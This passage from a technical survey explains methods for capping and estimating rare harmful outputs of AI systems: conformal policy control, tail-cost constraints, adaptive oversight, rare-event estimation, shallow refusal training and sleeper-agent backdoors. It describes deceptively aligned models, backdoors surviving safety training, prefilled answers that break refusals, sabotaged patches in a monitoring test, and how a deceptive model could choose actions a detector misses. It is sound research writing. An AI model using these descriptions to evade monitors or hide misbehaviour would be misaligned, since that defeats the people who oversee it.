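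These are measured averages, and CALIF has no formal guarantee. The method also assumes that the reference policy already answers the bare request well, because that policy's answers define the band. It suits a model that can already answer well but loses that ability under a crude reward, and it would hold back a model that needed to learn a new way of answering.

### Setting a cap from labelled harm

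*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the amount of harm designers will accept, which neither BSPO nor CALIF lets them specify. *Conformal* methods use labelled examples to set a threshold, with guarantees that hold for a limited number of examples and don't depend on the shape of the data's distribution. Here the threshold is a cap on the density ratio. A quantilizer has a similar cap, but its designers choose it without data on harm.

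Suppose the current coding assistant makes a small fix for 90% of bugs and restructures the code for the other 10%. Small fixes break something 1% of the time and restructurings 10% of the time, so 1.9% of its patches do damage. A newly trained assistant writes the same two kinds of patch but restructures 80% of the time, which would raise the damage rate to 8.2%. The designers will accept 5%. The method works as follows:

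1. The designers collect patches from the current assistant, which serves as the *safe policy* π₀, and label each one with its *loss*, here 1 for damage and 0 otherwise. They set these patches aside from the data used to train the new policy π.
2. For a trial cap b, they define a policy that gives each patch y a probability proportional to min(π(y), b·π₀(y)). A small b gives back the safe policy, and a large b gives the new one.
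3. They estimate this policy's loss by weighting each labelled patch by the policy's probability for it divided by the safe policy's. A patch that the capped policy would write four times as often counts four times as much.
4. They add an imaginary patch with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight, to allow for the next patch, which nobody has seen yet.
5. They begin with a small b and raise it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance, then use the last value that passed.

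With b = 1.6, restructuring gets 0.16, since that is smaller than 0.80, and small fixes keep their 0.20. These rescale to 44% and 56%, and the damage rate is exactly 5%. The imaginary patch makes the choice of cap more cautious. With 1,000 labelled patches in the proportions above, the cap falls to about 1.34 and the assistant restructures 40% of the time. With 10,000 patches, the cap is about 1.57.

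Rescaling makes the final density ratio larger than b. In this example, b is 1.34, but the rate of restructuring rises from 10% to 40%, a ratio of 4. To write patches at these rates, the designers can draw from the new assistant and keep every small fix and about one restructuring in six.

The search starts at the most cautious cap and stops at the first failure, so every cap tighter than the chosen one has also passed. If designers instead estimated the loss at many caps and picked the loosest one that looked acceptable, they would tend to pick a cap whose loss they had underestimated by chance. Some tighter caps might also have failed, since the true loss may go up and down as b increases.

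### What Conformal Policy Control guarantees

Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

$$\alpha+B\,K\,\varepsilon$$

where α is the tolerance and B the largest possible loss. K measures how quickly the weights change as the cap changes, and ε how much the chosen cap moves, on average, when one labelled example is replaced by another. With enough data, one example should make little difference, and the extra term should be small. The designers can study the weights because they know the probabilities both policies assign. They don't need to know how the harm depends on the output.

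The theorem assumes that the safe policy's own expected loss is no higher than α and that the mix of situations stays the same. It also requires exact weights, which the researchers say take too much computation when the data comes from several earlier policies. They approximate those policies by a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the version they ran.

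The guarantee holds on average over situations and possible sets of labelled data. When the loss is 1 for damage and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the overall probability of damage. The probability of damage could still be far above α for a particular kind of bug report, or for a designer who drew an unrepresentative sample. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is less informative about individual decisions.

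Very small tolerances require a lot of data. Even if none of n labelled patches did damage, the imaginary patch alone contributes 4/(n + 4) to the estimate when the largest weight is 4. Meeting a tolerance of one in 10,000 would take about 40,000 labelled patches with no failures.

The experiments used much looser tolerances. In one, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. The method kept violations at the 20% target on three datasets, and in some cases the restricted learner predicted more accurately than the unrestricted one. In another, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without a cap, nearly 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best designs found, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on impossible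 sequences.

A third experiment tested a related method that adjusts a filter rather than the policy. The filter removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. These results support the method for frequent, moderate failures that somebody can label, but the experiments didn't test it on rare disasters.

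### Constraining the tail of a cost

Two assistants can have the same average loss and very different worst cases. If one causes $1 of damage with every patch and the other causes $100 with one patch in a hundred, both average $1 per patch. *Safe RLHF*, an earlier method, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harmfulness, then limits the average cost, so it would treat the two assistants alike.

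Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with a reference policy's. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of outputs does not exceed, so that Q(0.99) separates the worst 1% from the rest. Their method, called RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\!\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

where κ is the required improvement and the weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights cover all outputs equally. Putting all the weight on the top 5% targets the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst 5% of outputs.

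The constraint counts reductions in cost but ignores increases. If the weights are equal and κ is 10, a policy that lowers the cost by 20 for the lower-cost half of its outputs satisfies the constraint, however much worse the other half gets. With CVaR weights, a policy could similarly satisfy the constraint while the worst 1% got worse, if the next 4% improved enough. The theorem therefore guarantees a reduction of κ in the weighted cost only if no part of the distribution with positive weight gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that these increases typically approach zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

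They trained a 3-billion-parameter model using RAD with several choices of weights. By the cost model's scores, 55% of the answers were safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail but a higher average cost and lower helpfulness scores from the reward model, which is the trade-off the method is meant to offer. With equal weights, 92% of the answers were safe, so RAD's more elaborate constraint brought no benefit unless it emphasised the tail.

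Those percentages come from the same cost model that the training used. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, and called the rest ties. The results varied by seven or eight points between training runs, so the 3.7-point difference means little. Two versions that emphasized the tail less did better, with answers judged less harmful in 28% and 30% of cases and more harmful in 20% and 21%.

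When its condition holds, the guarantee applies to the tail of the *cost model's scores*. Chittepu and colleagues estimate that tail during training from sampled answers. A one-in-a-million answer will almost never be in the sample, so the constraint controls the worst few per cent far better than an extremely rare disaster.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

All of these methods set their limits before the policy goes into use, whereas *Calibrated Collective Oversight* (CCO) keeps adjusting. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply it to an agent that proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(a). One of them is a harmless *baseline action* a₀, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several weaker overseers also score every action. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

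$$U(a)-\lambda\sum_i\big|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)\big|$$

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The penalty grows with the difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for the baseline. It applies in both directions, so an action that the overseers prefer to the baseline also incurs it.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η(ℓ − α). With a target α of 5% and a step size η of 0.3, a full loss raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. One full loss therefore offsets 19 harmless actions, which matches the target of one full loss in 20 actions.

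The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After t actions, the total change in λ is η times the difference between the total loss and αt. But λ can't rise indefinitely. Above some level λ̄ the penalty outweighs any advantage in utility, so the agent always takes the baseline action, no loss occurs and λ falls again. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss is therefore at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t}$$

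With λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the system may have 11 more losses than the target rate allows. That adds 3.7 percentage points to the loss rate over 300 actions and about 0.04 over 30,000.

This bound holds for the losses that actually occur, even if an adversary chooses the situations. Unlike the guarantee for Conformal Policy Control, it therefore doesn't depend on a stable mix of bug reports. But it requires the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they give a harmful patch and the baseline identical scores, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will prevent the patch.

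Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software bugs. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the researchers secretly instructed it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each patch, with each copy seeing the patch and four random files from the project. The quickest patch was the baseline.

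Always choosing the thorough patch fixed 29.0% of the bugs but let a planted flaw through 55.0% of the time. Always choosing the baseline fixed 12.0% and let no flaws through. With a target of 5%, CCO fixed 14.3% of the bugs and let a flaw through 5.0% of the time. With a target of 20%, it fixed 17.7% and let a flaw through 17.0% of the time.

The system clearly tracks its target, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Choosing the thorough patch at random for one bug in eleven, and the baseline otherwise, would also give a flaw rate of 5% and fix about 13.5% of bugs. CCO beats this by less than one percentage point, or two or three bugs out of 300. Its adaptability is more useful. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, CCO stayed within about two points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well above it.

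In a text adventure game with moral choices, CCO also lowered the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, against a target of 10%, and the agent's average score fell from 54 to 49.

Since λ rises only after a loss, the system can't learn from a disaster until one has happened. Designers could start with λ high enough to force the baseline action. But with a target of one in a million, each harmless action would lower λ by less than a millionth, so the agent might do nothing useful for a very long time. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

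### When nobody can label the harm

Suppose the assistant sometimes writes a patch that copies passwords into a public log, and reviewers never notice. If no patch in the comparison data contained anything similar, BSPO may treat the fragments that do the copying as unsupported. Training then discourages them, even if no one recognises the harm and the reward model gives the patch a high score. But if the comparison data included such patches and reviewers liked them, the boundary includes them and training makes them more common. CALIF offers less protection, because a patch that leaks passwords can look like ordinary code and fall inside the band.

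The methods that use harm labels can become less cautious when harm goes unnoticed. Under CCO, every unnoticed leak counts as a harmless action and lowers λ, so the agent gives the overseers' concerns less weight. Overman and Bayati showed that random errors in the observed losses do little damage in the long run if they average out, but overlooked harm doesn't average out. If a judge catches only half of the flawed patches, a system that holds the reported rate at 5% has a true rate of 10%. RAD's cost model also learns from human judgements of harm, so the tail of the measured cost can shrink while the tail of the real cost grows.

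Conformal Policy Control treats unnoticed leaks as zero losses and so raises the cap. The cap still gives some protection, because the quantilizer's guarantee also covers unlabelled harm, but this is useful only if the safe policy rarely leaks passwords. If the labelled loss never reaches the tolerance, the algorithm removes the cap. A designer who suspects that the labels miss some harms could set a maximum density ratio in advance and use the labelled data only to lower it.

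## Rare failures that ordinary testing misses

Developers who rely on labelled examples of harm need the harm to happen often enough for someone to see it. They can wait for that if each mistake is small. Christiano calls a setting *low-stakes* if a few decisions never matter much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. In a *high-stakes* setting, a single action can do irreversible harm, so good average behaviour isn't enough.

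### When average behaviour is enough

Suppose the coding assistant works on a website where engineers can undo any patch within minutes. The assistant will sometimes break something, especially when a new kind of bug report arrives. The engineers then label the bad patches and retrain the assistant, which makes similar mistakes rarer. They don't have to foresee the difficult reports, because the damage done before retraining is small.

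Christiano turned this into a target. Let ρ be the most that one decision can matter, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on a mistake, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a well-behaved system, the total loss should be at most about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

With ρ = $10 and k = 100, that is a total loss of $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 per decision. The average falls to 10 cents over 100 million decisions and keeps shrinking, because the total grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The proof covers only a simple class of learning problems, but Christiano expected neural networks to behave similarly.

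Low-stakes situations still need good oversight. Christiano pointed out that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understood.

If one decision can do $1 billion of damage, the same formula allows a loss of $100 trillion over a million decisions, so it offers no protection. Retraining doesn't help if a patch has already erased a hospital's only copy of its patient records. The assistant has to avoid that patch the first time, so the designers need to know beforehand how likely such a patch is.

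### One in a million

Suppose the assistant writes such a patch once in a million attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 1\%$$

In a billion uses, it should happen about 1,000 times.

A clean test result therefore provides little information about an event this rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 10,000 tests without a failure is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.0003. So after 10,000 clean tests, the designers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the designers would need about 3 million clean tests, all representative of actual use.

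A limit on average divergence from the base policy adds little protection. Suppose the base policy writes the disastrous patch once in a million attempts, and training makes it more common but leaves everything else in proportion:

| Probability after training | KL divergence in nats | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Expected number in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 1% | 1,000 |
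| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000014 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | over 99.9% | 1 million |
| 9.5% | 1.0 | over 99.9% | 95 million |

With a budget of 1 nat, far below the 6 to 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n sampling, the model could still produce the disastrous patch in almost one attempt out of ten. Testing would reveal an increase that large, but a tenfold increase would probably go undetected, both in tests and by anyone monitoring the divergence. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise the rate to at most one in 10,000, which is still too high over many choices.

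### The limits of searching for failures

Developers can find rare failures faster by deliberately looking for them. In *adversarial training*, a *red team* searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model on those inputs until it handles them properly. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that Christiano founded, explains in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) why this may not be enough.

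Its example is a powerful engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The assistant must never suggest something that would do large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The researchers call behaviour *catastrophic* only if it must never happen even once. They assume that developers have a *catastrophe detector*, a second system that examines a suggested action and reports whether it would be catastrophic. Running the detector on every action after deployment would cost too much, but developers can use it in training. With M as the assistant, C as the detector and D as the distribution of project descriptions x, they want to know

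$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

A red team may find no catastrophic input even though the probability of a catastrophic failure is above zero. Users will try things that the red team didn't think of, and attackers may search harder than the red team did. The assistant might also be *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it has harmful aims but behaves well when it suspects that it is in training. It might not need to recognise training, though. If it misbehaved at random once in a million actions, it could easily get through training without misbehaving and still cause a catastrophe over a long period of use.

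The researchers propose treating the red team as a process that generates inputs, and estimating how likely it is to succeed even if it never has. A deceptive assistant that is very good at recognising tests should still occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity. A harmless assistant would hardly ever design a doomsday device by accident, because that takes many deliberate steps. So even a rough estimate might be enough to tell the two apart.

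The researchers want to use the network's internal workings to estimate the probability of a failure without having an example of one. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when an action is extreme in 20 respects at once, and each respect depends on a different internal feature of the assistant that is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to detect by sampling. But if one cause activates all 20 together, the probability is 1%.

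The researchers give a similar example of how their approach can fail. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that models one layer at a time may treat them as two independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of a match. The researchers considered the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason. At that point, their methods had not beaten estimates based on searching for inputs.

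### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text of a specified kind, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and asked how often a particular word fragment would be its top choice to come next. To find the true frequencies, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of text. They chose 256 fragments with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

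*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights the results to correct for the change in distribution. Suppose the assistant fails only on one kind of bug report, which makes up one in a million of the reports it receives. Testers build a generator that produces this kind 10% of the time, draw 1,000 reports from it, and see 100 failures. They give each failure a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵. The weighted average is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, the correct rate. Wu and Hilton built such generators by calculating which input fragments would make the target output more likely. One generator adjusted each position in the text separately. The other took a random walk through whole texts, so it could exploit combinations of fragments.

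Their main alternative, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding a failure. They recorded the model's internal state just before its output for about 65,000 inputs and split each state into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial states, and counted how many would produce the target. This is accurate if the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be. As a simple baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

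Both kinds of importance sampling did better than recombining internal states, which did better than the normal distribution. The normal distribution barely improved on guessing the same value every time. Adjusting positions separately worked better than the random walk on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton still wanted better methods based on internal states, because importance sampling doesn't work if its search finds no failures. In an extreme case, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower an estimate based on internal states might also prevent failures that nobody has found, whereas lowering an importance-sampling estimate means training on the failures the search found,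 which is essentially adversarial training.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed that the ranking of methods depends partly on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs, and recombining internal states tended to overestimate their probabilities.

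Parulekar and Liu also tested *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might become six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the selection until some states produce it. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage.

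When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better than splitting because its errors were usually overestimates. Penalizing underestimates heavily seems right for a catastrophe, but a method that overestimates on these models may not do so on others. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain at the bottom of the range, where one in a billion means about four occurrences in the whole reference sample.

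Both studies used small models, random text and individual word fragments. A developer worried about one fragment could block it, but a harmful plan may run to thousands of fragments and take many forms.

In a simpler kind of network, researchers can already estimate the probabilities of rare events well without sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with random, untrained weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They calculated how the averages, correlations and departures from a normal distribution change from one layer to the next. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would have been less accurate than always guessing zero.

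If this method worked on trained networks, developers could train a model directly to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that had never occurred. But its good guarantees hold only for random weights, and it does not account for the structure that training gives them. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to copy another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

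### Forecasts for larger deployments

Language models usually sample their answers, so a model may refuse a harmful request a thousand times and then comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

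Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This is equivalent to assuming that

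$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-c}$$

where the fitted line determines C and c. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.03%, or e⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 1.8%, or e⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 14% (e⁻²) for one query in 10,000 and 37% (e⁻¹) for one in 100,000. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure at all.

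Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful answer instead of all possible ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that.

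For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the highest ones. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimating less often is useful because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The total risk of a deployment can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain. Jones and colleagues used samples of 1,000 queries to forecast this total risk, and their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts that assumed a normal distribution.

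They also tried 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for forecasts that used the normal distribution. Answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

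These forecasts depend on ten queries, so a slightly different test set can change them a lot. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, but attackers who change their requests after seeing what works would make the two distributions differ.

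Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly used a single specified answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes less compute and counts every answer that a judge model considers harmful. The paper first shows that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes get a harmful answer. Across 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next fragment of text, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

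They then used importance sampling on the answers instead of the inputs. They altered the model's internal activity so that it complied more often, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

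The method also produced estimates as low as five in a trillion, but the researchers had no independent way to check those. They excluded from the comparison any query for which 10,000 ordinary samples had shown no harm. If the original model's rare failures take a form that the altered model seldom produces, a limited sample will probably miss them, making the estimate too low.

Small changes in wording had large effects. One harmless-looking rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%, so a low estimate for one query is weak evidence about similar queries. Estimates for many queries together were more informative. Angell and colleagues took 7,725 reworded requests, measured the risk for 30% of them, and closely predicted the chance that the rest would include a query above a given level of risk. As in the earlier forecasts, the measured and predicted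 queries came from the same source.

### When the detector misses the harm

An estimate of tail risk, like the methods that rely on labelled harm, counts only the harm its detector detects. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge makes mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could evade it.

The Alignment Research Center replies that an unreliable detector can still help tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. If the detector has even a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action, a deceptive model should trigger it more often than a harmless model. This works for comparing models, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the harm, because nobody knows how much the detector misses.

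The reply fails if the detector can never recognise some catastrophic actions and the model knows which ones they are. A deceptive model could then choose only those actions and look the same as a harmless model. False alarms are also a problem. If the detector wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless actions, and a deceptive model takes a catastrophic action that the detector catches once in a million actions, false alarms outnumber real ones by ten to one.

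The researchers would use a weaker but trusted AI system as the detector and give it several advantages. It could spend longer on each action than the stronger model did, question that model about each part, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand. These measures should help, but flagging whatever the detector doesn't understand would also rule out some good actions, as Dai's rule for supervisors does.

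They also hope to distinguish an action that is harmless from one the model chose so that it would look harmless. The two may appear identical from outside, so the distinction would have to come from the model's internal workings. In 2024 they had not prioritized better detectors, because they thought they were more likely to fail at finding a way to estimate the probabilities than at finding a definition of catastrophe whose probability was worth estimating.

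## Behaviour that training never reached

Testing the coding assistant on web applications doesn't show how it will handle the hospital's infusion pump, and training it on web applications doesn't determine this either. Two assistants that write identical patches for web applications get the same reward and the same KL penalty, even if one would write careful code for the pump and the other would write dangerous code. Situations that are rare in training have little effect on the reward or the penalty. If one training report in a million concerned a medical device, and the policy diverged from the base policy by 10 nats on those reports, the average divergence would rise by only 0.00001 nats.

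How the assistant handles the pump depends on what the base policy would have done and on *generalisation*, meaning how the changes from training on web applications carry over to other code. Generalisation can go wrong even if every output in training was right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and the two habits earn the same reward until someone moves the coin. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives. A nice model and a deceptively nice model behave identically in training, so the reward can't favour either.

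### What reinforcement learning leaves in place

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how much of a model's behaviour reinforcement learning changes. At each point in trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems, they compared the trained model's probabilities for the next word fragment with those of the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They measured the difference using *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a relative of KL divergence that treats the two models symmetrically and never exceeds 0.69 nats.

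The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% in a model trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. A model trained to copy example answers differed from the base model at many more positions, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point. Where the reinforcement-trained models differed from the base model, they mostly reordered options that were already likely under it. The DAPO model's top-ranked option was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and the SimpleRL model's more than 90% of the time.

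The researchers then tested whether these few changes explained the improvement. They let the base model write, but drew the next fragment from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. With SimpleRL, an average of 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the fragments, raised the base model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to the trained model's 25%. The DAPO model was much stronger, and matching its 44% took about 280 substitutions, or 8% of the fragments. When they reversed the roles, so that the SimpleRL model wrote and the base model supplied about 29 fragments per answer, accuracy fell back to 8%, although most of the substituted fragments looked reasonable.

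So the base policy's habits largely survive reinforcement learning, including any bad ones that training never had a chance to change. The swaps also show that two policies can agree on 96% of an answer and still differ threefold in how often they solve the problem, so agreement on most fragments is poor evidence of similar results. A few fragments could presumably also make the difference between a safe patch and a harmful one. The researchers saw similar sparsity on graduate-level science questions, so it isn't limited to mathematics. But they didn't test models that use tools or act over a long period, which would worry a hospital more.

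### Safety training in the first few words

Training can miss part of an answer as well as a whole kind of situation. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers suspected that these openings accounted for most of the models' safety, so they tested the base version, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

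A base model's training data contains enough refusals that the model can continue one once it has begun. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing only the first few tokens of its answers, and Qi and colleagues found that it had mostly done so. They measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its base version along harmful answers, and it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

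They traced this to the situations that come up in training. People who write example answers don't normally begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to penalise what it would write there.

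An attacker can exploit this by writing the opening of the answer. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. A model that samples its words will also occasionally fail to open with a refusal by chance, which can have the same effect. This may partly explain why Angell and colleagues found so many requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

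Further training can undo the refusals quickly too. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The training changed the first few tokens of its answers most. The refusals lasted better when the training objective restrained changes to those tokens. Keeping a policy near a reference model helps here because the designers know which part of its behaviour they need to preserve.

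Developers can also extend safety training deeper into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models more robust to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that, between the 20th and 100th fragments, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. Models may also recognise harmful text without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful text from harmless text far into an answer, but the signal is clear only if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Ordinary safety training hasn't connected this knowledge to what the model writes next.

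### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately created a gap of this kind. They gave language models *backdoors* by training them to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the input. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound patches but switch to insecure ones when the prompt mentions a certain date.

The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, which included supervised fine-tuning on good examples, RLHF and adversarial training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Both results are to be expected given the training objective. If the trigger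 never appears in safety training, a model that keeps the backdoor scores as well as one that loses it. Penalising misbehaviour on inputs that resemble the trigger favours a model that distinguishes them from the real one.

Later work, much of it on good behaviour that developers want to keep, shows that planted behaviour doesn't always last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) lists results on both sides. The effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when a model went on to reinforcement learning for capabilities, and models trained towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model. But in one study, some effects of training on documents about good behaviour faded once the model learned new capabilities, and in another, a small share of conflicting examples erased them.

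The order of training matters too. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers mixed a model's own ordinary answers into the training that planted a behaviour, and the model kept both the behaviour and its score on a science test. When they added the same answers only afterwards, the score recovered but the behaviour faded. The two results came from separate runs, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

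Khursheed and colleagues suggest that trained character may have lasted in earlier studies because the later reinforcement learning didn't reward the opposite. That would explain much of the disagreement but not all of it, because harmless training can also wear a behaviour away. A backdoor is more likely to last because later training rarely includes the situation that triggers it.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can fail to remove conditional misbehaviour that already exists. Because they planted the backdoors themselves, we cannot infer from their experiment whether, or how often, ordinary training produces such misbehaviour.

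### Misalignment that spreads from reward hacking

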